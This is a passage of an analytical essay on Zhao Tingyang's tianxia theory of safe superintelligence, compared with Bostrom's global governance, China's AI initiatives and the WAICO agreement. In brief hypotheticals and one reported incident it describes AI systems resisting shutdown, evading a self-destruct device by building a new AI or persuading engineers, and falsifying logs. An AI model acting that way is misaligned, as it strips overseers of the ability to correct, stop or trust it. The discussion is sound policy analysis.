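The book is about what Zhao calls Super Artificial Intelligence, which would outperform general AI and be conscious of itself. The "myth" in the title is the story of its arrival, and the "elegy" is for the humans who would lose their place as the subjects of history. Present AI is still a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time. Zhao thinks such a machine cannot properly handle infinity or questions about itself. A "super Turing machine" with free will could rewrite its own programs, and even society's norms, to suit its needs.

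Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If a system counts as Super Artificial Intelligence only when it is self-conscious, the danger from such systems will always involve self-consciousness. That does not show that an equally capable machine without self-consciousness would be safe. A machine told only to design better batteries might resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not design batteries while it was off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 falsified logs, and this can be explained without supposing that they were conscious.

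Self-reference is also less unusual than Zhao's account implies. Ordinary programs can read and change their own code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that any program can be rewritten to have access to its own text. Zhao could reply that reading one's rules is different from judging that they should change. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes self-consciousness sound like an ability, which a machine might have without any inner experience. On that reading, his worry is much the same as that of AI researchers who fear a system that improves itself, and his contrast between consciousness and capacity largely disappears.

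Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks a superintelligence could be dangerous without turning against people. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), his 2026 book argues that the greatest threat is a superintelligence's "autonomous logic" rather than malice. Even a machine with the right values might wreck civilization if it carried out human goals without limit.

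Zhao's most unusual claim, made in 2019, is that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because these are the basis of all hostility. Much work on alignment, by contrast, tries to teach machines what people want and care about. Zhao has a point, since a machine that wanted prestige or revenge would be alarming. But a machine can learn about desires without acquiring them, as a doctor can understand an addict's craving without sharing it. A machine that knew nothing about what people value could also easily harm them by mistake.

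### Three conditions of safety

Zhao's 2018 essay, as Ding summarizes it, proposes at least three basic conditions for safe superintelligence: boundless energy, a self-destruct device and a new kind of politics.

The energy, perhaps from extremely efficient solar power, is supposed to prevent people and superintelligence from competing for resources. It would remove one cause of conflict, but probably not for long if the machines kept multiplying. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use. If machines started by using as much power as people do now and doubled their use every two years, they would need all of that sunlight after about 26 years. They would also want land, metals and chips, and might want freedom from human interference, which abundant energy would not provide. This condition also seems inconsistent with the claim that all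 hostility comes from human desires, because machines that might fight people over electricity could be dangerous without learning anything from us.

Zhao's second condition is a kind of bomb inside the AI that would destroy the system if it tried to modify its own programming. One advantage of the bomb is that the attempt itself would trigger it, so nobody would need to predict whether the AI will ever rewrite itself. Alan Turing's work on computation implies that no general test can make that prediction for every possible program.

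But a clever machine might not need to modify its own program. It could write a new AI without a bomb, or persuade an engineer to do so. It is also unclear which changes should trigger the bomb. Training adjusts a model's weights, so a bomb triggered by every adjustment would make further training impossible. If these adjustments didn't trigger it, the bomb would miss the main way in which such systems change.

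Zhao may have given up on the bomb. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discusses a thought experiment called the "Gödel bomb" and says its proposer has abandoned it. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved important theorems with statements that refer to themselves. Yang's summary doesn't name the proposer, but the idea closely resembles Zhao's, and Zhao's 2019 paper also draws on Gödel, so Yang probably means him.

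Yang would instead make "humans as ends" the supreme principle of a superintelligence. If people ordered it to shut down, it would comply without arguing them out of it or copying itself to survive. This depends on the AI keeping the principle, but if Zhao is right that a self-conscious AI could rewrite any of its rules, it could rewrite that one too.

### From the bomb to a world order

The bomb would also need a political authority behind it, because even a perfect device does nothing if developers leave it out. A company might omit it because it slows the product down, and an army might omit it because an enemy could learn to set it off. The authority would have to make every developer in the world install it, including those whose governments wanted it left out.

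Zhao's third condition is meant to deal with people like these. According to Zhou, Zhao argues in the 2022 book that the tianxia system should control capital and power, and that only such a system can manage technological risk. The wording about using global authority to limit high-risk behaviour is Zhou's, but the idea follows naturally from Zhao's view that some questions belong to world sovereignty.

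This argument does not justify the word "only". It is plausible that no company or country can control superintelligence alone, and Zhao has argued separately that bodies made up of states will put those states first, but this doesn't show that every other arrangement must fail. The American and Chinese governments might police AI together out of concern for their own survival rather than for the world as a whole.

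Bostrom's argument for global governance runs through similar steps but starts from a different danger.

| | Bostrom | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a technology fatal? | It makes destruction easy, or rewards states for attacking or racing | It becomes conscious of itself and rewrites its own rules |
| Who has to be restrained? | A few destroyers, rival states, or many people who each do a little harm | The machine, and the companies and governments behind it |
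| What can engineering do? | Gain time by developing protective technology first | Provide abundant energy and a self-destruct device |
| What must politics provide? | Preventive policing and effective global governance | A tianxia system that controls capital and power |
| Must the peoples accept it? | The argument does not require it | Yes, because acceptance is part of what tianxia means |

Zhao and Bostrom both think that a technology could end civilization, that engineering alone will not prevent this, and that the present system of states cannot be relied on to prevent it either. Zhao is more specific about AI, which appears in Bostrom's paper mainly as one candidate among several, while Bostrom covers more ways a disaster could happen. Suppose an obedient, unconscious AI helped a small group design a deadly germ. Zhao's bomb would not go off, because the machine had not modified itself,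 and extra electricity would make no difference. Only his third condition could help, and it would have to include something like preventive policing, which his list omits. Xiaohu Zhu, who translated Bostrom's paper into Chinese, wrote in a foreword that humanity needs to improve its abilities in both preventive policing and global governance.

Zhao's main addition is his call for politics to control capital. Bostrom knows that people want money and that competition may push a developer to launch an unsafe AI, but his world authority would settle only the gravest disputes between states. Zhao's authority might decide whether anyone could finance a superintelligence project, so it could act before anybody had built a data centre or trained a dangerous model. It would also be more powerful than Bostrom's, because a body that can decide which investments are too dangerous has power over most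 of the economy.

Zhao is not well prepared to say how it should use that power. He says little about capitalism in *All under Heaven* because, as Zarrow reports, he thinks readers already understand that it is exploitative. That might be enough in a book about international politics, but a proposal to control the financing of AI needs an account of who would own the machines and receive the profits.

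### Technology and despotism

Zhao also fears what people might do with new technology while they still control it. According to Zarrow, he warns in *All under Heaven* that it could support a higher level of despotism, or even bring about a world apocalypse. The first danger resembles Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism".

Zhao hopes that knowledge will spread. Powerful countries exploit weaker ones partly because they know things that others do not. He expects these advantages to disappear gradually as information networks turn private knowledge into common knowledge, and zero-sum contests to become increasingly pointless.

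If everyone could build the most powerful AI systems, no despot could monopolize them, but a few people bent on destruction could build them too. If the systems remained as hard to build as they are now, fewer people could cause a catastrophe, but those in control would have much of what a despot needs. A tianxia authority that restricted access to AI to prevent a disaster would therefore also restrict the spread of knowledge that Zhao counts on to prevent despotism.

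### Which has to come first?

In his writings on AI, Zhao makes a tianxia system a condition of safe superintelligence, so the system would have to exist first. But in his 2024 interview he said the system would have to wait for AI and for energy sources such as fusion, so each seems to depend on the other coming first.

Zhao explained the delay by saying that a world system needs particular material conditions, which loud moral declarations can't replace. By his account, the Zhou court ran out of land to distribute, but cheap energy and capable machines might let a modern centre remain generous to its members.

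The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of AI. On this reading, people would first use unconscious machines to help create the tianxia system, which would then control the development of conscious ones. Zhao does not spell this out, but his theory supports the distinction, since he thinks the existential danger comes from what AI might become.

The sequence works only if the gap between the two kinds of AI is long enough. Suppose suitable AI is ready in year *a*, abundant energy arrives in year *e*, the institutions take *n* years to build, and superintelligence becomes possible in year *s*. Then the later of *a* and *e*, plus *n*, has to come before *s*. If suitable AI existed today, but abundant fusion power arrived in 2045 and the institutions took twenty years, the system would be ready in 2065. The dates are illustrative, but fusion and world constitutions both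 tend to be slow projects. The gap would also be risky, because a machine that helped to run the world's energy supply or currency would be very hard to switch off if it began to rewrite its own rules.

Governments could try to delay superintelligence with a treaty such as MIRI's, which might hold it back for decades. But Zhao said in 2024 that all current international strategies still belonged to *Realpolitik*, politics based on power and national interest, and that the conditions for moving beyond it did not yet exist. It is therefore difficult to see how he could keep both his timetable and his claim that only a tianxia system can manage the risk. If self-interested states could hold the technology back until 2065, they would have managed the risk for forty years without such a system. If they could not, the system would probably arrive too late.

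The easiest solution would be to begin with AI. A world authority over frontier AI alone would need inspectors and a register of chips, neither of which depends on fusion, and the single currency and world tax could come later. Zhao would have to accept that part of his system could be built before its material conditions are met, and explain why this part was tianxia and not just another treaty.

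### Cooperation and doubt

In the same interview, Zhao listed cooperation between people and AI among the main political questions of the future. He also asked whether the two could develop "trans-subjectivity", his term for an ethics that does not start from one party's own point of view. His version of the golden rule is never to treat others in ways they would not want, whereas the traditional rule is based on what you would not want for yourself.

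Zhao recommended the rule for relations between people and did not apply it to machines. If it did apply to them, the self-destruct device would be hard to justify, because a self-conscious AI presumably would not want a bomb inside it. To cooperate with people under the rule, an AI would also have to learn what they want, which Zhao had described in 2019 as the most dangerous thing for it to learn.

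By June 2026 he sounded less sure that anything would work. In a recommendation for Yang's book, published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Zhao called it timely but added that "all response strategies have their shortcomings and may prove ineffective". He wrote that better solutions were still needed and that he hoped time would wait for humanity. Taken literally, "all" includes his own strategy, but he did not single out any, and a short endorsement of someone else's book is not a retraction.

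## Do China's proposals for governing AI follow tianxia?

Since 2023 China's government has published plans for governing AI, and in July 2026 it persuaded 28 other countries to sign an agreement founding an international organization. Some of the plans' language resembles Zhao's, such as phrases about the fate of all humanity and benefits for everyone. But the plans leave each state in charge of its own AI, which is close to the opposite of what his theory requires.

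Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023, and China (2025) later submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology. China released a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and Xinhua published the full text as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same time. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a platform for practical cooperation before the founders signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi (2026) opened that year's conference with the speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance*.

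### What the new organization can do

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat. Its functions are

- to match members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- to help countries build up their AI skills and capacity;
- to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards;
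- to encourage joint research and open-source software;
- to promote global governance of AI, in line with the UN's own process;
- to cooperate with other international organizations.

None of these lets WAICO inspect a laboratory, license a training run or order anyone to stop. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it would have no authority over a system that an army was training.

The Council needs two thirds of its members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. Thirty-eight countries had signed by November 2026. If they all joined, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. (For the original 29, Magliveras gives 13 votes, but two thirds of a 20-member quorum is 14.) China would apparently have one vote, like every other member, and if all 38 voted, it would need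 12 allies to block a proposal.

The first few members could have much more influence, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two countries would then be a quorum and could outvote the third. Magliveras worries that even one vote in favour might be enough, and it would be if only two countries attended and the other abstained.

WAICO's members will pay according to their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and the Council may take account of how rich they are. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept it from companies, individuals and other governments, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund WAICO, though this is less worrying because WAICO does not regulate AI companies.

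Any state may apply to join, and members may leave with at least a year's notice. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). An opinion article, The Business Times' *Waico*, notes that the original 29 included no G7 country and no member of the European Union. The United States, where most of the companies that writers on AI risk want controlled are based, was therefore not a founder.

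In late November 2026 WAICO was still mostly a plan. Its agreement needs three countries to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, and three days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and would keep working to get the organization running. Russia's Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement, though its foreign ministry still had to notify China, which keeps the official record. Klerk, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date when both the agreement and the Russian resolution accepting it take effect. Unless a third country had also ratified the agreement, that date probably applies only to the resolution.

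### Equal sovereignty or world sovereignty

China's 2023 Initiative opens by describing AI governance as a matter that affects the fate of all humanity. Zhao holds that such matters belong to world sovereignty and that states should no longer make the final decisions on them. The Initiative instead calls on states to build consensus through dialogue. It affirms that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The 2025 plan includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles.

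Equal rights are an understandable demand from countries that expect others to shut them out, but an awkward basis for controlling a dangerous technology. A small state that wanted to train a model its neighbours considered reckless could cite the Initiative in its defence. Zhao's world authority would at least have grounds to overrule that state, because the danger would extend beyond its borders. Zhao also expects a tianxia system to require substantial changes to states' political systems, whereas in the Initiative China opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' social systems.

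China has a more immediate disagreement with the AI-risk proposals, over access to chips. It uses the Initiative to oppose exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. The obvious target is American export controls on chips, but MIRI's draft treaty and the mutual sabotage strategy also rely on keeping chips from some countries. The word "unilateral" leaves room for restrictions that everyone has agreed to, but that exception would be hard to apply to a treaty that two great powers used to deny chips to countries that never signed it.

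Chinese policy comes closest to Zhao on the spread of knowledge. Xinhua's summary of Xi's speech, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), lists openness and win-win cooperation as the first observation, which includes support for open-source AI. Zhao likewise hopes that knowledge will stop being a private advantage of the strong. Both positions make central control harder, because once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy, whether it is based on Bostrom's proposals or on tianxia.

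### A new body beside the United Nations

Zhao considers the UN inadequate, but official Chinese policy puts it at the centre of AI governance. In the 2023 Initiative, China supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing.

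WAICO is nonetheless independent of the UN, and Magliveras sees it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. He is scornful of the UN's record on AI, which consists largely of resolutions, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue that held its first session in July 2026. He does not expect these to produce binding rules. If WAICO produced binding rules, he thinks the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of the discussion. He also mentions that others have suggested China will use WAICO to influence what happens at the UN.

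On this reading, China has lost patience with the UN, like Zhao, but has responded differently. WAICO's members are governments, their delegates will presumably bargain, and a government that dislikes the result can leave, so Zhao's objection to the UN applies to WAICO too. WAICO also starts with only 38 signatories, compared with the UN's 193 members, so for now it is less of a global forum than the UN. A commentary in China's *Economic Daily* defends WAICO by arguing that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries have far too little representation in it. The second complaint is fair, but adding another organization, without the main Western countries, could easily make the fragmentation worse.

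Some Chinese scholars do not want a single framework. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that countries and companies define the risks of AI in ways that suit them. American talk of existential risk from frontier models, for example, makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. She thinks a unified framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries test different models of governance in practice and learn from one another. This works well when failures are small enough to learn from, but countries might not get that chance if one country's model let through a technology as destructive as Bostrom's black ball.

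### Who could stop a dangerous project?

If a company in a member state began to train a system that other governments believed could escape human control, the Council might discuss it, and the company might already be breaking a safety standard the members shared. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. But its listed functions do not include inspecting for compliance or imposing penalties, so the company's home government would still decide whether to intervene.

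WAICO has nothing like the Zhou king's punitive expeditions or the military strikes in MIRI's draft treaty. Xi does treat loss of control as a real danger. According to Powell's summary of his speech in *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, he insisted that AI must remain under human control and called for laws, monitoring and early warning. National governments could take all of these measures by themselves. The talks between Washington and Beijing, which might eventually restrain the two leading AI powers, are outside WAICO.

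WAICO's weak powers are also a protection. Without the power to inspect anyone, it can't spy on them, and a future director who wanted to rule the world would have very few means of doing so. The Business Times argues that WAICO could still shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. For example, if many members adopted the same technical standards and trained their engineers on the same Chinese models, switching to something else would become expensive. That influence might determine whose software a hospital in Senegal used, but it would not stop a laboratory in California, or one in Hangzhou that had Beijing's support.

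### The shared vocabulary

Several official phrases have a near equivalent in Zhao's theory.

| Official phrase | Where it appears | Nearest idea in Zhao | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Community with a shared future" | 2023 Initiative | A world that includes every people | Zhao wants a common system and says it is not a community |
| "International public good" | 2025 Action Plan | Putting the world's interest before the state's | The plan leaves states to supply the good |
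| "Win-win cooperation" | Xi's 2026 speech | Confucian improvement | A slogan, not a condition that a decision must satisfy |
| "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" | WAICO agreement | Acceptance by the peoples | Governments do the consulting, and a two-thirds vote can override the rest |

The last two rows show that the rules matter as well as the wording. In a win-win deal, every party gains, as Zhao requires. Under the WAICO agreement, however, 26 of the 38 signatories could approve a standard that brought the other 12 no benefit, and those 12 could not veto it for that reason.

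"Community with a shared future", in the first row, is the official phrase that people most often connect with tianxia, yet Zhao told *Vestnik RUDN* in 2024 that tianxia is a system and "not a community". He explained that a community requires more, because its members must share beliefs and values. He wants different cultures and religions to coexist without having to agree, and does not expect any single faith to unite the world. The Chinese government also praises diversity among civilizations, so the disagreement may be mainly about the word "community".

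Phrases about humanity as a whole are weak evidence of any particular influence. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that technology which will shape humanity's future "must be shaped by all humanity", and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His words are at least as close to "no outside" as anything in the Chinese texts, yet nobody supposes that he was drawing on tianxia.

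### Does tianxia inform Chinese statecraft?

Tang thinks China's proposals for governing AI do follow tianxia, and mentions "digital tianxia" in a 2025 essay for the SOAS China Institute. In Tang's view, Xi's speeches often echo tianxia's moral vocabulary. The main example is Xi's launch of a Global Governance Initiative in September 2025, when he promised a more just and equitable order, spoke of dialogue and mutual learning between civilizations, and rejected power politics. Tang regards the "community of shared future" as a way of testing the tianxia vision, and sees proposals for governing AI as an extension of it. The essay also describes Chinese conduct at odds with Xi's words. A few weeks after the speech, Chinese patrols in the South China Sea were issuing sharp warnings to Philippine vessels.

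This evidence is suggestive but thin. In the same speech Xi promised to strengthen the United Nations, which fits poorly with Zhao's theory. The tianxia that Tang describes is also mostly the older, imperial version, in which a virtuous centre attracts its neighbours and receives their homage. China's recent offers look a little like that. Powell reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years in the speech, along with regional centres for applying AI and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers fit quite well with Zhao's account of how early China grew, in which what the centre had to offer drew neighbours into a whirlpool. But many rich countries give aid to win friends, and a thousand training places a year, shared among all developing countries, is a fairly weak attraction.

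Powell, a sympathetic commentator, reads the same speech as a case for "Digital Westphalia". The name refers to the peace treaties of 1648, which are commonly associated with state sovereignty and non-interference. He finds the philosophical roots of China's approach in Daoism, particularly its preference for working with nature rather than forcing it. This Daoist reading is as hard to test as Tang's, since almost any cooperative policy could be described as harmonious. His Westphalian reading fits better, because WAICO and the 2023 Initiative both leave authority with states.

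Zhao denies that his theory is a policy. When the *Vestnik RUDN* interviewer asked how it applied to Chinese foreign policy, he replied that it was political philosophy, not political strategy, and certainly not diplomacy, which he said he had never studied. He described diplomacy as a way of playing power politics without force and said it had no direct connection with tianxia. He added that the theory's effect on international politics was still unclear because the theory essentially rejects international politics.

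Zhao's denial is convincing about what he meant, but he cannot speak for the officials who write Xi's speeches. They could have borrowed from his books, or from the classics he also reads, without accepting his conclusions. Tang and Zhao may therefore both be right, if tianxia supplies some of the government's language but very little of its institutional design.

A Chinese proposal to let a world body overrule China about AI in China would be stronger evidence of Zhao's influence. The agreement China ratified in November 2026 falls far short of that. If the Council adopted a rule that China could not accept, China could leave after giving a year's notice and paying what it owed.

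## Could a tianxia order prevent an AI catastrophe without being a singleton?

WAICO cannot stop a dangerous project, because it leaves each state in charge of its own AI. Zhao would not let states make the final decision when a danger threatens everyone. Such an order might stop the project, but it might need a singleton's powers to do so. Nobody seems to have applied Bostrom's definition of a singleton to tianxia in any detail, so any answer has to be inferred from what he and Zhao wrote separately.

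A singleton needs both supremacy, meaning that it can prevent any threat to its position, and effective control over the major features of its domain.

### The Zhou kings

The Zhou king comes close to meeting Bostrom's requirement that a singleton have effective control. He granted his vassals their land and took contributions from them, which roughly matches Bostrom's examples of territorial allocation and taxation. He also let them keep their own economies and customs, which is compatible with a singleton because it need not run everything.

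The Zhou king did not have supremacy. In Zhao's 2009 account, two large sub-states together could match the king's army, and the threat of revolution was one of the system's safeguards. In Zarrow's summary of Zhao's later book, however, the vassals were so numerous, and therefore so small, that they could not threaten the king. Both accounts can be true if no vassal was dangerous alone, but a singleton has to be able to prevent every threat, including one from a coalition. By the traditional account, the Marquis of Shen, a vassal, and the Quanrong, a people from the west, joined forces and killed the king in 771 BC.

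Whether an order is a singleton also depends on how its members can remove a ruler. Voters in a democratic world republic could remove the president, and the republic would still be a singleton because the same state would go on making and enforcing decisions. The Zhou had no vote or court that could remove a king, so his opponents had to fight him, and while they fought, nobody had the final say. The Zhou order was not a singleton, because its members could destroy the central authority as well as change who held it.

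### Zhao's modern version

Zhao's modern system would have more control than the Zhou kings had, because it could set everyone's taxes and change states' political systems. He doesn't say that it would allocate territory, but with those powers it would hardly need to.

It is harder to say whether a tianxia order would have supremacy. Zhao gives it no army and no single centre, yet he faults the United Nations for being unable to resist a superpower. To resist one, a world institution would have to be stronger than the strongest state or able to rely on enough other states for help. The China Story, an Australian research site, describes his world institution as the highest political authority, with global reach, in a world without hegemony of any kind. This is difficult to achieve, because an institution that can compel every state dominates them all, even if it is benevolent, and a superpower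 can ignore an institution that lacks that power.

Yang Shangru makes a similar point in *Schmitt的思想是否可構成對普世帝國的批判？* ("Can Schmitt's thought serve as a critique of universal empire?", 2017). He distinguishes two routes to permanent peace: an authority above sovereign states that settles their disputes, and an organization that sovereign states set up among themselves. He thinks tianxia takes the first route and is essentially a universal empire. It therefore faces the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt's question of who decides.

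A shared constitution might be enough in calm times. But in an emergency, somebody has to judge whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather, probably before the evidence is complete. If the world institution can make every state obey its judgement, it has supremacy and is a singleton, whatever Zhao calls it. If each state can judge for itself, there is no highest authority during the emergency, when one is most needed.

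### Dangers from states and from individuals

Most of the powers Zhao describes are for dealing with states, so they are much more useful against some of Bostrom's vulnerabilities than others.

| Vulnerability | What a tianxia order could offer | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2a: powerful states attack or race | Arbitration, supervision and punishment of states | Force that a coalition of strong states could not match |
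| Type-2b: many people each do a little harm | Control of shared resources, compulsory contributions and perhaps a world tax | A sure way to make a powerful state do its part |
| Type-1: a few people want to destroy everything | Pressure on states that fail to police their people | Its own means of finding those people |
| Type-0: well-meaning people cause an accident | Expert committees that can veto a risky project | Protection when the experts are wrong |

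The race to build superintelligence is a Type-2a danger, so a tianxia order would in principle be well suited to handling it. Zhao already puts weapons of mass destruction under world control, and he could easily add frontier AI. If a world institution could order every developer to stop at the same time, none would have to fear losing its lead by obeying.

The committees might also prevent some accidents. Zhao told Hanafi that he would choose leading scientists, such as winners of major prizes, who should know more about the risks of what people want to do. This is sensible, but experts can also misjudge risks, as physicists did when they underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion.

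The gap in policing is more serious, because Bostrom's strongest argument for surveillance is about individuals whom threats will not deter. Zhao cites Mozi's view that the world is too big for the highest government to manage alone, so it needs states and smaller units below it. He also thinks a good institution should work at every level, from the world down to the family. A tianxia order would presumably leave policing to states, which would follow the same principles as the centre. The prospect of mutual benefit would not dissuade someone who wants to kill everyone. Families and neighbours might notice such a person before any official did, but missing one could be enough to allow a catastrophe.

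Free movement could make the problem worse. Bostrom notes that because the world does not coordinate its controls on dangerous biology, bad actors can look for a country with laxer rules. In a tianxia order they could move there freely. The centre would then need to set a minimum standard of policing for every state and send inspectors to check that states met it. That would take it a long way towards the preventive policing that Zhao leaves out.

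### Case one: a hidden training run

Suppose the world has banned training runs above a certain size, and a large state, A, secretly starts one, claiming the data centre is for weather forecasts.

A Zhou-type centre would have the authority to supervise A but might have to rely on informants. Since people could live and work in any state, an engineer could leave A and report the project without becoming an exile, though A could stop its engineers from leaving. Bostrom also recommends better systems for whistleblowers. A modern tianxia institution would have a good claim to inspect the site, because the danger would affect everybody, but Zhao has not said who its inspectors would be. A compute treaty such as MIRI's would be the most likely to discover the run, as long as A needed many chips, because it would have a register of chips, trained inspectors and the help of national intelligence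 services.

Stopping the run would be harder than finding it. The Zhou king had twice as many divisions as a large sub-state, so he could act against A alone. Recreating that advantage would be very expensive. The United States accounts for roughly a third of the world's military spending, so a centre twice as strong would need about two thirds of what all countries now spend. Even then, it might be unable to force A to stop if A had nuclear weapons, because a few missiles that could destroy the centre's cities would protect A better than several extra divisions.

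The compute treaty has the same problem. It permits attacks on forbidden projects, but the United States and China would each think very hard before bombing a data centre in the other country.

Zhao's voting system would be too slow for this kind of emergency. The scientific committee could veto what voters chose but apparently could not start an action itself, and billions of people can't easily vote on secret intelligence. Zhao would have to give emergency powers to a person or council, who would then make the decisions instead of the voters.

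Suppose that two other strong states, B and C, protect A because they expect a share of the gains or think that the danger is exaggerated. If all three are large, a Zhou king has six divisions against their nine and needs allies. Bostrom observes that negotiations can drag on because one reluctant country agrees only after another has changed its mind. But a large training run may take only a few months. A modern tianxia institution would have to recruit the same allies without any divisions of its own. The treaty's Council would be paralysed as soon as either the United States or China took A's side.

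In all three orders, the loyal states would then have to let A finish or risk a major war. Yang Shangru applies another of Schmitt's objections to tianxia, that plans for universal peace cannot abolish war and only make it fiercer. That might happen here, because people who believe they are fighting for humanity's survival have little reason to compromise and may treat the enemy as a criminal instead of a rival.

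### Case two: a stolen model

In the other case, a small group steals a powerful model and plans to use it for an attack. The group would not need to train anything, so the treaty's inspectors would probably not notice. The inspectors could do more good before the theft, because thieves have fewer places to steal a model from if most large clusters of chips are in a few guarded facilities.

A Zhou king might never hear about the group, and if he did, it would be from local officials. The modern institution would do better only if it made states monitor how people used AI. Xuejian Zhou's idea of limiting high-risk behaviour could include such monitoring, but somebody would still have to design it and carry it out.

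If someone did notice, an ordinary police force could easily arrest half a dozen people. A punitive expedition would be a poor substitute, because it would target a state and would probably arrive too late.

The threat of punishment could still help indirectly. A group bent on destruction may not care about it, but governments have trade and territory to lose, so a strong centre could frighten them into better policing. Safety would then depend on the weakest police force. If each of 193 countries had one such group in a given year and a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping it, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one group succeeded.

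Strong states might also shelter the group, perhaps to use it against a rival and deny responsibility. The centre would then need to defeat or persuade those states, as with the hidden training run. But it would have less evidence to show potential allies, because satellites can find a large data centre more easily than a few people with a copied file.

### The dilemma

An authority that can stop every offender, no matter who protects the offender, has supremacy. If it also controls the major features of the world, it is a singleton. An authority is not a singleton if its members can overrule it by force, but they may use that force to protect a dangerous project.

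The centre can be strong enough to defeat an offender's protectors yet too weak to rule as a tyrant. Let *F* be the strength of the centre, *O* the strength of the largest coalition that would protect an offender, and *R* the strength of the coalition that would rise against a tyrant. A safe order needs *O* < *F* < *R*. For a Zhou king with six divisions, at most five divisions would protect an offender, and at least seven would fight the king if he became a tyrant.

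Divisions strong enough to depose a tyrant could also defend a forbidden laboratory. No choice of *F* can guarantee that *O* will be smaller than *R*, because whether it is depends on what states are willing to fight for.

The best case for thinking that a tianxia order could prevent an AI catastrophe without being a singleton is that the centre need not fight alone, though this is a partial answer. Other states have a reason to join the centre when it is clearly right and to leave when it abuses its power. Its strength would then depend on their support, much as a king in theory kept the mandate of heaven by governing well. Such an order could stop a reckless state, or even a small coalition, without being strong enough to rule against everyone's will.

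A tianxia order could prevent an AI catastrophe without being a singleton only if its members could tell in time whether the centre was right about the danger. Bostrom warns that some dangers leave room for denial, and that officials may be unable to explain others without spreading dangerous knowledge. A hidden AI project could present both problems. The evidence would be secret and technical, so states would struggle to tell an honest centre from one that had invented a threat to crush a rival. The order would therefore work best against dangers that nearly everyone recognized. There is no such agreement about superintelligence, so a state that doubted the danger might protect an offender in good faith.

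### Overwhelming power over AI alone

One way to avoid the dilemma would be to give a world authority overwhelming power over AI chips and no power over anything else. Without control over taxes, territory or other major matters, the authority would not be a singleton, at least initially.

Bostrom suggests starting with the areas where a black ball seems most likely. In biology, for example, he would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A similar system for AI might rent out computing from a few guarded data centres. But he warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

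An authority over chips could punish a country that imported them by stopping deliveries. If a country made its own chips, the authority would have to threaten something else, such as the country's trade or power stations. That would take general military or economic strength, either its own or lent by its members. If several strong members refused to help, the authority would be as unable to enforce its rules as the Zhou king was.

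A body that could turn off AI chips might also gain power beyond AI. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI, the body could dictate to almost any government. It could gain effective control over much of the world even if its charter stayed the same.

### Winning compliance through shared interests

A world institution would need less force if fewer states wanted to cheat. Zhao describes a "Confucian equilibrium," in which two parties are so closely tied that each gains if the other gains and loses if the other loses. A state whose rivals would share fully in its gains and losses would have little reason to race them. Zhao also argues that people who follow relational rationality are much more averse to risk.

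States have sometimes cooperated on this basis without a singleton. Under the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom counts as a success, countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those chemicals did not offer any country a chance to dominate the world, as advanced AI might.

At the Berlin discussion recorded by Zhao and colleagues, Luise Müller used Rousseau's example of a stag hunt. Any hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes all of them. Each does best to stay as long as the others stay, so they need reassurance that the others will stay more than they need policing. An AI race is like this only if states would rather hold back together than race ahead of the others.

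Suppose a state values winning the race at 10, joint restraint at 4 and a catastrophe at 0. If it is sure to win unless its project ends in catastrophe, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 60 per cent. If the others share enough of the benefits of safe AI to make restraint worth 8, it will hold back at anything above 20 per cent. Sharing benefits could therefore persuade governments to cooperate even if they thought a catastrophe much less likely.

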